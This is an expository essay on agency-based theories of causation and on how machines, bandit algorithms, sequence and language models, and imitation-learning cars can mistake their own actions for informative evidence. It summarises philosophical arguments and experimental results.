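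The second complaint matters more to a learner. Suppose the experimenter knows that her hand moves the needle because she once tested this by experiment. That experiment relied on other causal facts, and if she learned those by experiment too, those experiments relied on still others. The series must go on forever, return to where it started, or end with something she did not learn by recognising an intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, cite an argument by the philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Isabelle Drouet that interventionist grounds alone can never justify the claim that a given variable is an intervention variable.

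### The first causal relation

One way out of the circle is to separate meeting Woodward's conditions from knowing that they are met. M1 to M4 are about what causes what, not about anyone's beliefs.

Imagine a robot with no causal knowledge that has a button and a lamp in front of it. A random number generator makes it press the button on half of all occasions, whatever else is going on. The robot can discover just by counting that the lamp lights on 90 per cent of the occasions when it presses and on 10 per cent of the others. If the generator influences the lamp only through the pressing, its choices satisfy the conditions for an intervention, and the difference of 80 percentage points is the real effect of pressing. If the robot then presses the button whenever it needs light, it has learned its first causal relation without relying on an earlier one.

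The regress therefore shows that the robot could not defend its conclusion if somebody challenged it, not that a first causal relation is impossible to learn. People are often in this position. A child can see that a cup is on the table without knowing anything about how eyes work, as long as her eyes work.

The robot does depend on its builders, though. Suppose they had connected the pressing to a light sensor, so that the robot usually pressed at dusk, and a timer usually switched the lamp on at dusk too. The robot's counts could still come out at 90 and 10 per cent, and it would wrongly conclude that pressing lights the lamp. It could not detect the mistake from those two figures. In both cases, the robot has a habit of treating its own choices as if they came from outside the system it is studying. The habit works if the choices really do come from outside. A designer or evolution had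 to build it in, and it functions as a causal assumption even if the robot has no beliefs about causes.

The robot's first discovery is only that its pressing lights the lamp, not how. The button may be a dummy, and the lamp may respond to the robot's weight shifting on the floor. To learn that the button's position matters, the robot would have to rule out other routes from its pressing to the lamp, as M2 requires. It could use what it had already found out to do this, for instance by shifting its weight without pressing. The robot can first learn how its own acts relate to their results, then use those relations to investigate how things in the world affect one another.

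Knowing that the conditions are met is harder, even for people who know a lot about causes. Jørgensen and his co-authors illustrate this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and is sure that they have no common cause. His data fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well. Sofia is certain that A causes B, so she predicts that if he sets B to 5, A's average will stay at 0. (If B caused A, the average would become 2.5.) Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, A still averages 0, and Sofia says that this proves her right.

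Sofia accepts an action as the intervention she asked for only when the result agrees with her prediction. Someone who believed the opposite model could have dismissed Omar's last attempt in the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if everyone used Sofia's rule, every causal model that fitted the observational data would pass every experimental test.

They also prove that the rule is difficult to avoid. Consider four demands that each look reasonable:

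- If an action has exactly the results that a model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a certain intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies which the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention at all.

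Anyone who accepts all four is committed to Sofia's rule, at least for actions that make some difference to the data. To see why, suppose that an action counted as an intervention but did not have the predicted results. By the last demand, it creates no dependencies that the graph rules out. Some other intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one on several variables at once, will then predict its results exactly. By the first demand the action counts as that intervention too. It now counts as two interventions with different predicted results, which the second demand forbids. (The third demand is what allows us to bring the other intervention into the argument.)

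So a scientist who wants experiments to be able to refute her model has to give up some excuses, such as explaining away a surprising result by saying that the action changed several variables, or changed one of them in a complicated way. Jørgensen and colleagues give a simplified example about cholesterol. Suppose that a heart disease score averages twice a person's LDL cholesterol minus their HDL cholesterol, both measured from a baseline of zero. In observational data, the score rises on average by half a point for each unit of total cholesterol, and a model might treat total cholesterol as the cause. An action that raises LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by the same amount, but it raises the score by two points. If this action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, the model is wrong. Under Sofia's rule, one could save the model by saying that the action also interfered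 with how cholesterol affects the heart.

Stricter rules can also reject sensible models if the range of possible actions is wide enough. Another option is to count only the simplest action that makes the intended change. Volunteers who take up smoking for a study and start exercising hard to make up for it would not count, because they have done more than take up smoking. But the standard of simplicity has to come from outside the model. Scientists mostly rely on a shared sense of what a proper experiment looks like. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this will be enough when a language model proposes and judges experiments that a person carries out, since there is less reason to expect the two to share that sense.

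### Starting from elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, try to break the circle by taking certain actions as given. They picture a closed box with a row of dials, each showing some quantity, and a row of knobs underneath. To find out whether the third knob intervenes on the third quantity and on nothing else, one could open the box and trace the wires. But tracing the wires from the knobs is no easier than tracing the ones between the components, which would reveal the causal relations anyway. With the box closed, one can only check that the knob affects the third quantity and that quantity's effects, which requires knowing what those effects are.

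One response is to say that people can intervene only on the knobs, and to study only what each one does. The robot could do the same with its button. Janzing and Garrido Mejia call this solution "cheap" because it means giving up on understanding what happens inside the box.

They propose instead to start with a set of elementary actions and to define the direction of causation from those. In the statistical version of their definition, X causes Y if every elementary action is of one of two types:

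- It changes P(X) but preserves P(Y | X), the way Y depends on X.
- It preserves P(X) but changes P(Y | X).

In one of their examples, a child places a ball somewhere on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers further along, to where the ball has slowed down, changes that dependence but not the starting positions. These two simple actions make starting position the cause of speed. To change the speeds while preserving P(position | speed), one would have to change both the child and the barriers and adjust each to fit the other.

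The definition also gives answers where people have no firm opinion. Suppose an urn contains ten blue balls and ten red ones. The elementary actions are to swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and to add or remove a red ball. Swapping changes both numbers but keeps the total the same, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the number of reds. Under the version of the definition that applies to individual cases, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit this is surprising. If the balls were molecules and red ones turned into blue ones, the amount of product would count as a cause of the amount of raw material.

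The direction of causation can even reverse within a single system. When a rabbit hutch has plenty of food, adding rabbits raises the total eaten but not the amount each rabbit eats, while an appetiser raises both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount each one eats and leaves the total unchanged, while adding food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

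The definition doesn't remove every causal notion, because an action that "changes" P(X) presumably causes it to be different. If "changes" meant only that X has a different distribution when somebody performs the action, an experimenter who moved the barometer's needle only on low-pressure days would count as changing the pressure. To rule this out, the choice of action must not depend on the state of the system. Janzing and Garrido Mejia sometimes use coin flips to choose the actions, which achieves that but brings back a condition much like M3. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain why some actions are more elementary than others.

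The question may have an easy answer for a machine, because its builders give it a fixed set of basic commands. It could treat these as elementary and work out causal directions from them, without first knowing which variable each command intervenes on. Its conclusions would then depend on the commands. Suppose a robot could swap red and blue balls in an urn, and could also add or remove red ones. It would conclude that the number of blue balls affects the number of red balls. If it could still swap balls but could add or remove only blue ones, it would conclude that the number of red balls affects the number of blue balls.

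## Would a concept of cause built on agency be relative to the agent?

Two robots that can alter an urn in different ways may disagree about whether the blue balls affect the red ones. An agency theory seems to extend this problem to causes of every kind, because it explains causation through what agents can do. What causes what may then depend on who is acting. Hausman (1997), in *Causation, Agency, and Independence*, rejects agency theories partly because they are anthropomorphic in this way.

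An agency theory might imply that nothing caused anything before there were agents, or that what causes what would be different for creatures with different powers. It might also be unable to account for causes that nobody can control, such as the movements of continents. Menzies and Price answered all these objections by comparing causation with colour.

### Causes and colours

According to a common theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. This makes colour a secondary quality, one that can only be explained through how some kind of creature responds. Menzies and Price proposed that causation is also a secondary quality, but explained through acting instead of seeing.

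The theory of colour doesn't imply that sunsets were colourless before animals had eyes, or that grass would be a different colour if people had evolved to see it as they now see blood. We describe that situation by our own standards, and by those standards the grass is still green. Philosophers call this rigidification. We fix what a word refers to by how things are in the actual world, then use the word in that sense to describe every other situation.

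Menzies and Price treated causes the same way. On their view, the moon would still cause the tides in a world without agents, because moving the moon would be a way of moving the tides by the standards of actual agents. Price says that the concept of cause depends on human beings, but the things people apply it to do not.

David Lewis doubted that rigidifying achieves much. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he discussed the idea that something is valuable if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The worry is that cruelty would then have been good if people had been disposed to value it. A theorist can block this implication by rigidifying, so that "valuable" refers to what people are actually disposed to value. Lewis thought that this makes the worry harder to express but doesn't remove it. People who valued cruelty could rigidify too, and would then condemn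 our kindness in the same words.

Few people mind if colour is relative in this way, but someone who thinks that scientists discover causes may strongly object to causation being so. Rigidification keeps agency theories from implying absurd claims about the tides, but it doesn't show that our causal judgements are any better than those of creatures who act differently.

In 1993, Menzies and Price thought that agents with different abilities could not have rival concepts of cause. A giant can move things that a child can't, but both can reason by analogy from what they can move to what they can't, so they should end up recognising the same causal relations. Menzies and Price thought the only real alternative was a thinker with no power to act and therefore no concept of cause.

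### The San Francisco earthquake

Their answer depends on the same reasoning by analogy they needed for causes beyond anyone's control. For example, friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody has produced an earthquake by moving a continental plate.

An agency theorist could say that if someone could move the plates, they could produce earthquakes that way. Menzies and Price considered and rejected this view, because testing for a disposition can remove or hide it. Suppose a safety device cuts the current to a live wire as soon as anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but touching it would not give anyone a shock. Similarly, the arrival of an agent strong enough to push a continent might change how the plates behave.

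The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty about events shortly after the universe began, when it was too hot for atoms to exist, let alone people. We can hardly judge what would have happened if somebody had intervened in them, since we don't know what situation to imagine.

Menzies and Price relied on similarity instead. They held that an agent can bring about one event by means of another because of certain intrinsic, non-causal features of the situation. If a situation nobody can manipulate has the same features, we may infer that the events in it are causally related too. For example, seismologists can build and manipulate models of moving plates. The plates under California resemble these models in the relevant ways, so we may infer that friction between them can cause an earthquake.

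Woodward objects that the relevant resemblance is already causal. Small models often leave out causes that matter at full size. A slab of rock one metre across easily supports its own weight, but in a slab of the same shape a thousand kilometres across, the stress due to its weight is a million times greater. A seismologist who knows this will build her model of the plates from something much weaker than rock, but to choose the material she has to know that weight affects how the plates move. The model resembles the plates in the right way only if the same causes operate in both, and Menzies and Price wanted to explain causation without assuming any causes.

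Price replies that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone thinks there are causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, where nobody will ever intervene. The justification for this belief may be some non-causal similarity or a general principle, such as that the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Either way, Menzies and Price can use it too.

In *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity*, Marco Buzzoni defends the use of models differently, arguing that acting on a thing and acting on a model of it differ only in degree. Even an ordinary laboratory experiment simplifies the world, so applying its result outside the laboratory requires an extrapolation similar to that from a model to the thing it represents. And although astronomers can't touch a star, they can move their telescopes and pass its light through a spectroscope.

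These replies explain how people can reasonably believe in causes they can't control, but they don't answer the objection to the 1993 definition. Woodward can admit that the resemblance between model and plates is causal, because he never tried to define causation in non-causal terms. Menzies and Price did try, so they needed a resemblance they could describe without mentioning causes, and they never said what it was. The objection is less serious for Price's later project, which doesn't need such a definition.

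### Foreigners and agents in reversed time

Price later decided that he and Menzies had been wrong about rivals. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), he argues that causal concepts depend on the user's viewpoint, and that we can see this by imagining creatures who would apply the same concepts differently.

He compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on the other side of a border mean the same by the word as we do, but they apply it to us. Foreigners are real, and we can count them, map where they live and make mistakes about them. But travellers who find that foreigners use the word too learn that people are foreign only from somebody's point of view.

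For causation, the relevant point of view is that of someone deciding what to do. On Price's account, a person who is deliberating treats some matters as up to her, either directly or through something else she controls, and treats everything else as fixed. She has to count as fixed whatever she knows or could find out before choosing, because she can't consistently treat the same thing as both a known fact and something she is about to decide.

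Before they act, people can know much about the past but very little about the future, so they treat the past as fixed and the future as open, and think of causes as coming before their effects. Price imagines agents for whom this is reversed because they live in a part of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow, the direction in which heat spreads out and disorder grows, points the other way. They remember what we would call the future and plan for what we would call the past.

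Suppose a boy on Earth throws a stone and breaks a window. If the reversed agents could watch, they would see the broken glass first, then splinters gathering into a pane and a stone flying from it into the boy's hand. Price thinks they would disagree with us about which event was the cause, and that there is no objective sense in which we would be right.

Price also gives a more familiar example, from Woodward. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. The patient would have lived if a stranger from a distant city had turned up with some, but few people would say that the stranger's absence caused the death, because they don't regard such a visit as a serious possibility. Someone who did could reasonably call the absence a cause. In his terms, most people treat what distant strangers do as fixed, and this person does not.

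The reversed agents still deliberate, but their perspective differs from ours, as a foreigner's does. Price contrasts them with beings who don't act at all. Such beings would be like distant descendants of ours who no longer lived in tribes and had no use for the word "foreigner".

### What our perspective latches on to

Woodward accepts that people formed the concept of causation because they could manipulate things. But he thinks the concept is of a relationship that would hold whether or not anyone could use it. He calls it "bizarre and magical" to suppose that our ability to move X creates the connection between X and Y, since that would give human beings the powers of gods. Human actions are ordinary events, and some of them are interventions because of what causes them and what they cause. A gust of wind that knocks a barometer's needle down can be an intervention too.

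He also asks why evolution would have led people to project causes onto a world that contained only correlations, which seems a waste of effort. Price answers that the distinction between "here" and "there" also doesn't exist independently of anyone's location, yet nobody could get around without it. A traveller with a perfect map of a city still needs to know which point on the map is here. If causal concepts help agents decide what to do, it is not puzzling that people have them. Price also reverses the remark about gods, arguing that treating the human viewpoint as the correct one would be claiming a god's position for ourselves.

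Price supports his case with another thought experiment, in which only two wormholes connect us to some distant region. We send two matching clocks there, one through each wormhole, and on the far side they run in opposite directions. What we could bring about in that region, and by what means, depends on which wormhole we use. He concludes that people extend their causal concepts provisionally to places they can't reach, and may have to revise them when they learn more physics.

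One could reply that causes in the distant region come before their effects in whichever direction disorder grows there, and that travellers through either wormhole could measure that direction. The direction of causation would then be a physical fact about the region. The reversed agents would be right about their own part of the universe and wrong about the boy and the window. Price could accept the measurements and ask why anybody would call that direction the causal one. Perhaps it is just because agents can live and plan only in that direction.

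Hausman raised a similar question about agency theories when he asked what "in the world" our perspective as agents "grabs on to". His own theory explains the difference between cause and effect by independence. Roughly, an effect has other causes that are unconnected with the one we are considering. Low pressure makes a barometer fall, but so can a worn spring, which is unconnected with the pressure. An agent who pushes the needle down is another such cause. If this is right, agency theories describe a real feature of causation but mistake its source. Agents can use causes to control effects because causes and effects were already related in this way.

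Buzzoni agrees with Price that the concept of cause depends on action, but thinks Price draws the wrong conclusion from this. He argues that only someone who can move between points of view, at least in thought, can recognise them as points of view. Creatures able to do this could in principle settle their differences, because they would be describing the same reality. They might agree about the underlying structure that the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes. According to Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, she holds that this structure is the same for everyone, and that agents divide it into causes and effects according to their own limitations.

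In *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, DeWitt (2026) argues that Price's case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise. DeWitt holds that human concerns and practices determine how we identify causes, but that the causal relation itself is objective. DeWitt thinks Ismael's view is consistent with this.

These positions seem closer than their names suggest. We and the reversed agents could agree on a complete record of the stone and the glass, on which way disorder grows, and on what each kind of agent could achieve. We would disagree only about which event to call the cause, much as people from two countries can agree on everyone's nationality and still disagree about who the foreigners are. Someone who thinks "X causes Y" leaves a reference to the speaker's perspective unstated will side with Price, while someone who thinks it describes the structure that both kinds of agent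 could agree on will side with Ismael or DeWitt.

### Could an intelligent tree have the concept?

The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined intelligent trees that can perceive and think but can't act. Menzies and Price held that such a tree would have no concept of cause. Price still holds this view, because the rules for using the concept require being an agent. Buzzoni says the same of any being without a body, since it would lack the real interaction with its surroundings that the concept depends on. He also doubts that a creature could see at all if it couldn't act on the world through its sense organs. If so, Dummett's trees may not be possible.

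A tree could arguably have the concept too. It might have stood for many years beside a barometer, where storms followed the needle's ordinary falls with probability 0.66. Occasionally a bird landed on the needle and pushed it down, and storms followed those falls with probability 0.31, the same as when people moved the needle. The bird's landing had nothing to do with the weather, so it was an intervention in Woodward's sense. A clever enough tree could notice the difference and predict what would happen if a squirrel or the wind moved the needle. It could learn much more if it overheard people describing their experiments.

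This tree would pass most of the test for having a concept of cause. It could tell seeing from doing, at least when others act, and could apply the same distinction to events that nobody controls. It could not apply the concept to its own acts, since it has none. It would also have little reason to care about causes, which fits Woodward's remark that a creature that only watches doesn't need a notion of cause.

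The answer depends on whether having a concept requires using it for its normal purpose. If it does, the tree lacks the concept of cause, just as someone who knows every rule of chess but has never wanted to win may not quite understand the game. If representing the right distinction is enough, the tree can have the concept. The second view seems more plausible for most concepts, since someone who has never been hungry can still understand what food is. But the tree learned about causes by watching a bird intervene, and we have not shown that it could have learned this if nothing had ever disturbed the barometer.

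### A machine with a point of view

The agents in these arguments have mostly been people or imaginary creatures like them. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, ask what physical properties an agent would need in order to have a causal perspective. Their "causal agent" is a machine with sensors, actuators that change things outside it, a memory that records what both have done, and a learning system that finds patterns in the records. It also needs an energy supply that keeps it from settling into equilibrium with its surroundings.

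A sensor stays in a low-energy state until the world does work on it and pushes it into a higher one. An actuator starts in a high-energy state, like a drawn bow, and does work on the world. Neither can be perfectly reliable, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out a noiseless device.

In Milburn and Shrapnel's simplest example, a machine fires particles at a hill. Fast ones go over the top and never return, while slow ones roll back and hit the machine's sensor. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often. Its learning system receives a reward whenever a particle returns, so it starts to fire slow ones more often. It has learned that firing a slow particle brings a particle back. An observer who can't see the machine's records sees only a device that heats a distant object less than it used to. Milburn and Shrapnel conclude that causal relations appear only from the inside.

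A second example shows how much experience such learning needs. Suppose that the machine has two actuators, and that its sensor responds when exactly one of them fires. There are four ways to set two actuators, and 16 possible rules that say whether the sensor responds to each setting. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule that is wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, the machine needs N trials, where

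N ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

If ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.01, N is 37. Any wrong rule gives the wrong answer for at least one of the four settings, so if the machine chooses its settings at random, a wrong rule will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. A rule that is wrong less often than this must be the right one. After 37 trials without noise, the machine will very probably have found the right rule.

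Milburn and Shrapnel say that sensors alone would not have been enough. A rover on Mars might find that its light and temperature readings rise and fall together, though neither causes the other. This is true, but it doesn't show that only a machine with actuators can learn about causes. The records of actuators and sensors also contain only regularities, which can mislead a machine as they misled the robot whose button-pressing depended on a light sensor. Actuators help only if something sets them independently of what the machine is studying, and something other than an actuator can provide that independent variation, as the bird did for the tree.

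The model also gives Price's reversed agents a physical form. Running the machine's equations backwards in time turns its sensors into actuators and its actuators into sensors. In the particle example, the learned pattern stays the same. Milburn and Shrapnel speculate that no such agent could discover from its own learning which way time runs in the universe as a whole. It has only its own sense of time, which consists in the growth of its records.

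The model frees causal perspectives from any dependence on human beings, as its proposers claim. But Evans and colleagues, who develop it further, admit that it still depends on there being agents of some kind. They even say that the relations the machine learns describe its own internal states, not the world, and that the machine projects them outwards. To talk about causes in the early universe, before there were any agents, we would have to rigidify again, and Lewis's complaint would still apply. The model also assumes that actuators change things, so, like Price's later project, it explains causal concepts better than causation itself.

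Price pointed out another limitation to Milburn and Shrapnel, and they accept it. Their machine has a causal perspective and can choose its actions at random, but nothing in it corresponds to making up one's mind, which Price thinks is what creates such a perspective.

### Machines that act differently from people

On this model, machines could disagree with people about some aspects of causation but should agree about its direction. Any machine that people build and run on Earth uses up energy in the same direction of time as they do, and records the past and not the future. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, argues that causal claims are objective enough if all agents share the same basic structure of deliberation, because the truth of those claims then doesn't vary arbitrarily from one agent to another. Machines that plan as people do would share that structure.

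Agents may well differ in which causes they can find. Evans and colleagues describe an agent whose only actuator is a light source and whose only sensor is a light detector. It could learn only how light behaves. Agents with the same sensors and actuators should arrive at much the same causal model, so they treat each such group as sharing a perspective. A scientific instrument widens a group's perspective, but its members still learn about causes only from within that perspective.

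An agent can be unable to detect something without disagreeing with agents that can. Most people can't find their way by echoes as bats do, but as Buzzoni points out, we can build sonar that works by the same causal processes. A machine limited to light would know less about sound than we do, but it wouldn't believe anything about sound that we would have to reject.

Real conflict can arise when two machines describe the same system at the same coarse level but act on it in different ways. In the earlier cholesterol example, the heart disease score averages twice LDL minus HDL. Suppose two machines can measure only total cholesterol and the score. One has a drug that raises LDL alone, so it concludes that each unit of total cholesterol adds two points. The other has a drug that raises LDL and HDL by one unit each. This drug raises total cholesterol by two units and the score by one point,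 so the second machine concludes that each unit adds half a point.

Both machines experimented properly, and each can use its own conclusion to predict what its own drug will do, but neither could safely use the other's conclusion. Someone who could measure LDL and HDL separately would see why, and could predict the effect of either drug. There is a fact about what the drugs do, and the conclusions conflict because of limits on what the machines can do and measure. But a doctor told only that total cholesterol adds two points per unit would need to know which drug the machine had used.

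## When does a machine's own action count as an intervention?

A machine can act without intervening. The robot with a button and a lamp pressed the button itself, but when a light sensor determined when it pressed, its records made it look as if pressing lit the lamp, which was false. Researchers have found related mistakes in gambling algorithms, language models and self-driving cars.

### Going against an inclination

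In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has noticed that sober gamblers pick M1 when the lights are not blinking and M2 when they are, and that drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know this about themselves. The four combinations of sober or drunk gamblers and blinking or non-blinking lights are equally common. The machines detect which combination is present and adjust the probability of a win accordingly.

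| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | *0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | *0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | *0.10* | *0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4, or 0.15, but the law requires 0.30. State inspectors pay gamblers to play a machine chosen at random and find that each machine pays out with probability 0.30, so the casino passes.

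Drunkenness and the lights influence both which machine the gamblers play and whether they win, so the gamblers' ordinary choices violate Woodward's condition M3 and are not interventions. The inspectors choose at random, so their choices are interventions and correctly show what each machine pays on average. But the two averages are equal, so they don't help anyone choose a machine. Standard bandit algorithms compare these averages, and in simulations they did no better than tossing a coin.

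A gambler can do better by treating the inclination as a clue. Someone who feels drawn to M1 must be either sober with no blinking or drunk with blinking. In those situations M1 pays 0.10 or 0.20, an average of 0.15, while M2 pays 0.50 or 0.40, an average of 0.45. The same holds in reverse for someone drawn to M2. A gambler who always plays the other machine therefore wins with probability 0.45, three times as often as one who follows the inclination. Bareinboim and colleagues express this as a rule: choose the a that maximises

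E(Y_a | X = x)

Here x is the machine the gambler was about to play, and Y_a is 1 if playing machine a would win and 0 if it would lose. To estimate these values, one can interrupt the gambler just before each play, record x, and then pick a machine at random.

In simulations of 1,000 plays, an algorithm that ignored inclinations finished about 150 wins short of the best possible strategy, as expected from an average loss of 0.15 wins (0.45 − 0.30) per play. An algorithm that recorded inclinations finished 11 wins short, and one that also started with data on ordinary gamblers' results finished about one win short.

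With a different set of payouts, ordinary gamblers won more often on M1 (0.40 against 0.15), but a randomised trial slightly favoured M2 (0.375 against 0.35). Gamblers who went against their inclination again won with probability 0.45, more than they would by always playing either machine.

The inspectors' report records interventions, and a gambler who relied on it would win only 30 per cent of the time. The gambler's own experiments are more useful here because they also include what the gambler was inclined to do. But an outsider could have published the same information by asking each gambler about their inclination.

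The method also requires somebody to overrule the inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical. It should be easier with software, which can log the action it was about to take and then take another. Software may not even have hidden inclinations, if it records everything its choices depend on. But it can still have them if the part that learns from results has less information than the part that chooses.

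### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

The standard algorithms did not account for the hidden factor that the gamblers' choices depended on. A sequence model, which predicts each item from the earlier ones as language models do, can make the opposite mistake by treating its own uninformed choice as if it were based on hidden knowledge.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. Each box is equally likely to have the prize, so if the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

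P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The expert's choice reveals where the prize is, so the model is right to predict a prize with certainty.

Now suppose that the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it again predicts a prize with certainty, and would have done so for the other box too. The correct probability is ½. To get this answer, the model must treat its choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from θ to a:

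P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

What the model finds in the box is still evidence about where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues compare this distinction between the model's actions and its observations to a mechanism in the brain. The brain sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system so that people don't mistake their own movements for outside events, which may be why they can't tickle themselves.

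The error can also grow over time. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the probability that it is the best should fall from 0.2 to about 0.08. But the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, and the probability rises to 0.33. Each further loss on machine 3 raises it again.

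Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays for each way of treating past actions. In one run, a model that treated its choices as the expert's played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it mostly played machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

This correction requires causal knowledge. If opening a box somehow made the prize appear inside it, the model's certainty that a randomly chosen box held the prize would be justified. The expert's records would look the same in that world, with a prize in every box the expert opened, so more records of the same kind would not help distinguish the two cases. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model make its own choices during training while an expert says what the right choice would have been. This works only if an expert is available.

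Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found that a model can also learn from its own failures. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. The experts always knew the code, so the model learned to predict that the padlock would open after somebody had set the last five switches, even when the model had only guessed the settings. They then trained it on its own attempts, labelling the failures. The gap between its predicted chance of success and the true one, on a standard measure, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16 to 17 per cent, so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions.

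Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake about the model's future actions. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses, and starting with a heart wins half the time. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond. A model that learns from these players and then imitates the winners starts with a diamond one time in three, but whenever it does, it plays two more diamonds and wins. In effect, it chooses its first card as if a random player will choose the others. If it were repeatedly retrained on its own winning games, it would start with a diamond half the time, then two thirds, then four fifths.

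### Do language models make this mistake?

Ortega and colleagues expected language models to be prone to the same error, because writers usually know things that their text doesn't reveal. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a research paper's author is called Maxwell. As the model continues, it treats its guess as a statement by someone who had read the paper, so it repeats the claim with more confidence.

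Experiments on language models have since found behaviour that fits this account, though other explanations are possible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and planted wrong answers in the record of each model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even very large models that were almost perfect when the record was correct. A record full of errors is normally evidence of a careless writer, and the models may have continued as a careless writer would.

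The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training directs a model toward the correct answer rather than the most likely continuation. Another possibility is that the models did better because their input no longer included their earlier reasoning.

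Reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and asked them to check it before writing their own. On one set of competition problems, the score of a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 52 to 18 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99. Most models still did worse when they were told that the solution was wrong. But most of the wrong solutions came from other models, so this is mainly evidence that text from any source can influence a model too much.

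*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers a closer parallel. Researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move and added a sentence saying that, on double-checking, its second choice was correct. If the model was less than 70 per cent sure of its original move, it always switched. Even when it was at least 95 per cent sure, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. Such a sentence is normally good evidence because some checking came before it. Here the model had done no checking, much as there was no expert behind its choice of box.

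A model can avoid the mistake only if it can tell its own words from other people's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) notes that pretraining gives a model no reason to learn this, since nothing it writes affects what it reads next. Models that had been through further training did spread their predictions over fewer possible continuations when the preceding text was their own. Recognising its own words is necessary for a model to treat them as interventions, but it could recognise a guess as its own and still trust it too much. A more direct test would present the same sentence once as the model's guess and once as a statement by someone who knew the answer, and check that only the second changes what the model predicts about the facts.

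### Braking when the brake light is on

Developers often train robots and self-driving cars by imitation, using recordings of what an expert saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A system that sees the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause.

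A system that just copies the brake light can fit the recordings extremely well. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each time. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes off one frame after it stops. The system is wrong only on the first frame of each braking episode and the first frame after it ends, so it is right on 980 of the 1,000 frames. But when the system drives the car itself, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes.

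A system may drive worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one system could see the car's recent path and another could not. The system that could see the path was better at predicting the expert's actions in new recordings. But when driving, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

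To find out which inputs the expert was responding to, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act with any combination of its inputs hidden. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations, each representing a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. They let the network act under different hypotheses and recorded its scores. A network that relies on the brake light soon does badly. They used regression to estimate which inputs went with high scores, so they didn't have to test every combination.

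In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 possible combinations of them, this method identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. A rival method that learned by matching the expert's behaviour needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well. The first method needed fewer because the recordings had already taught the network how to act under each hypothesis, so it used its attempts only to find out which hypothesis was right.

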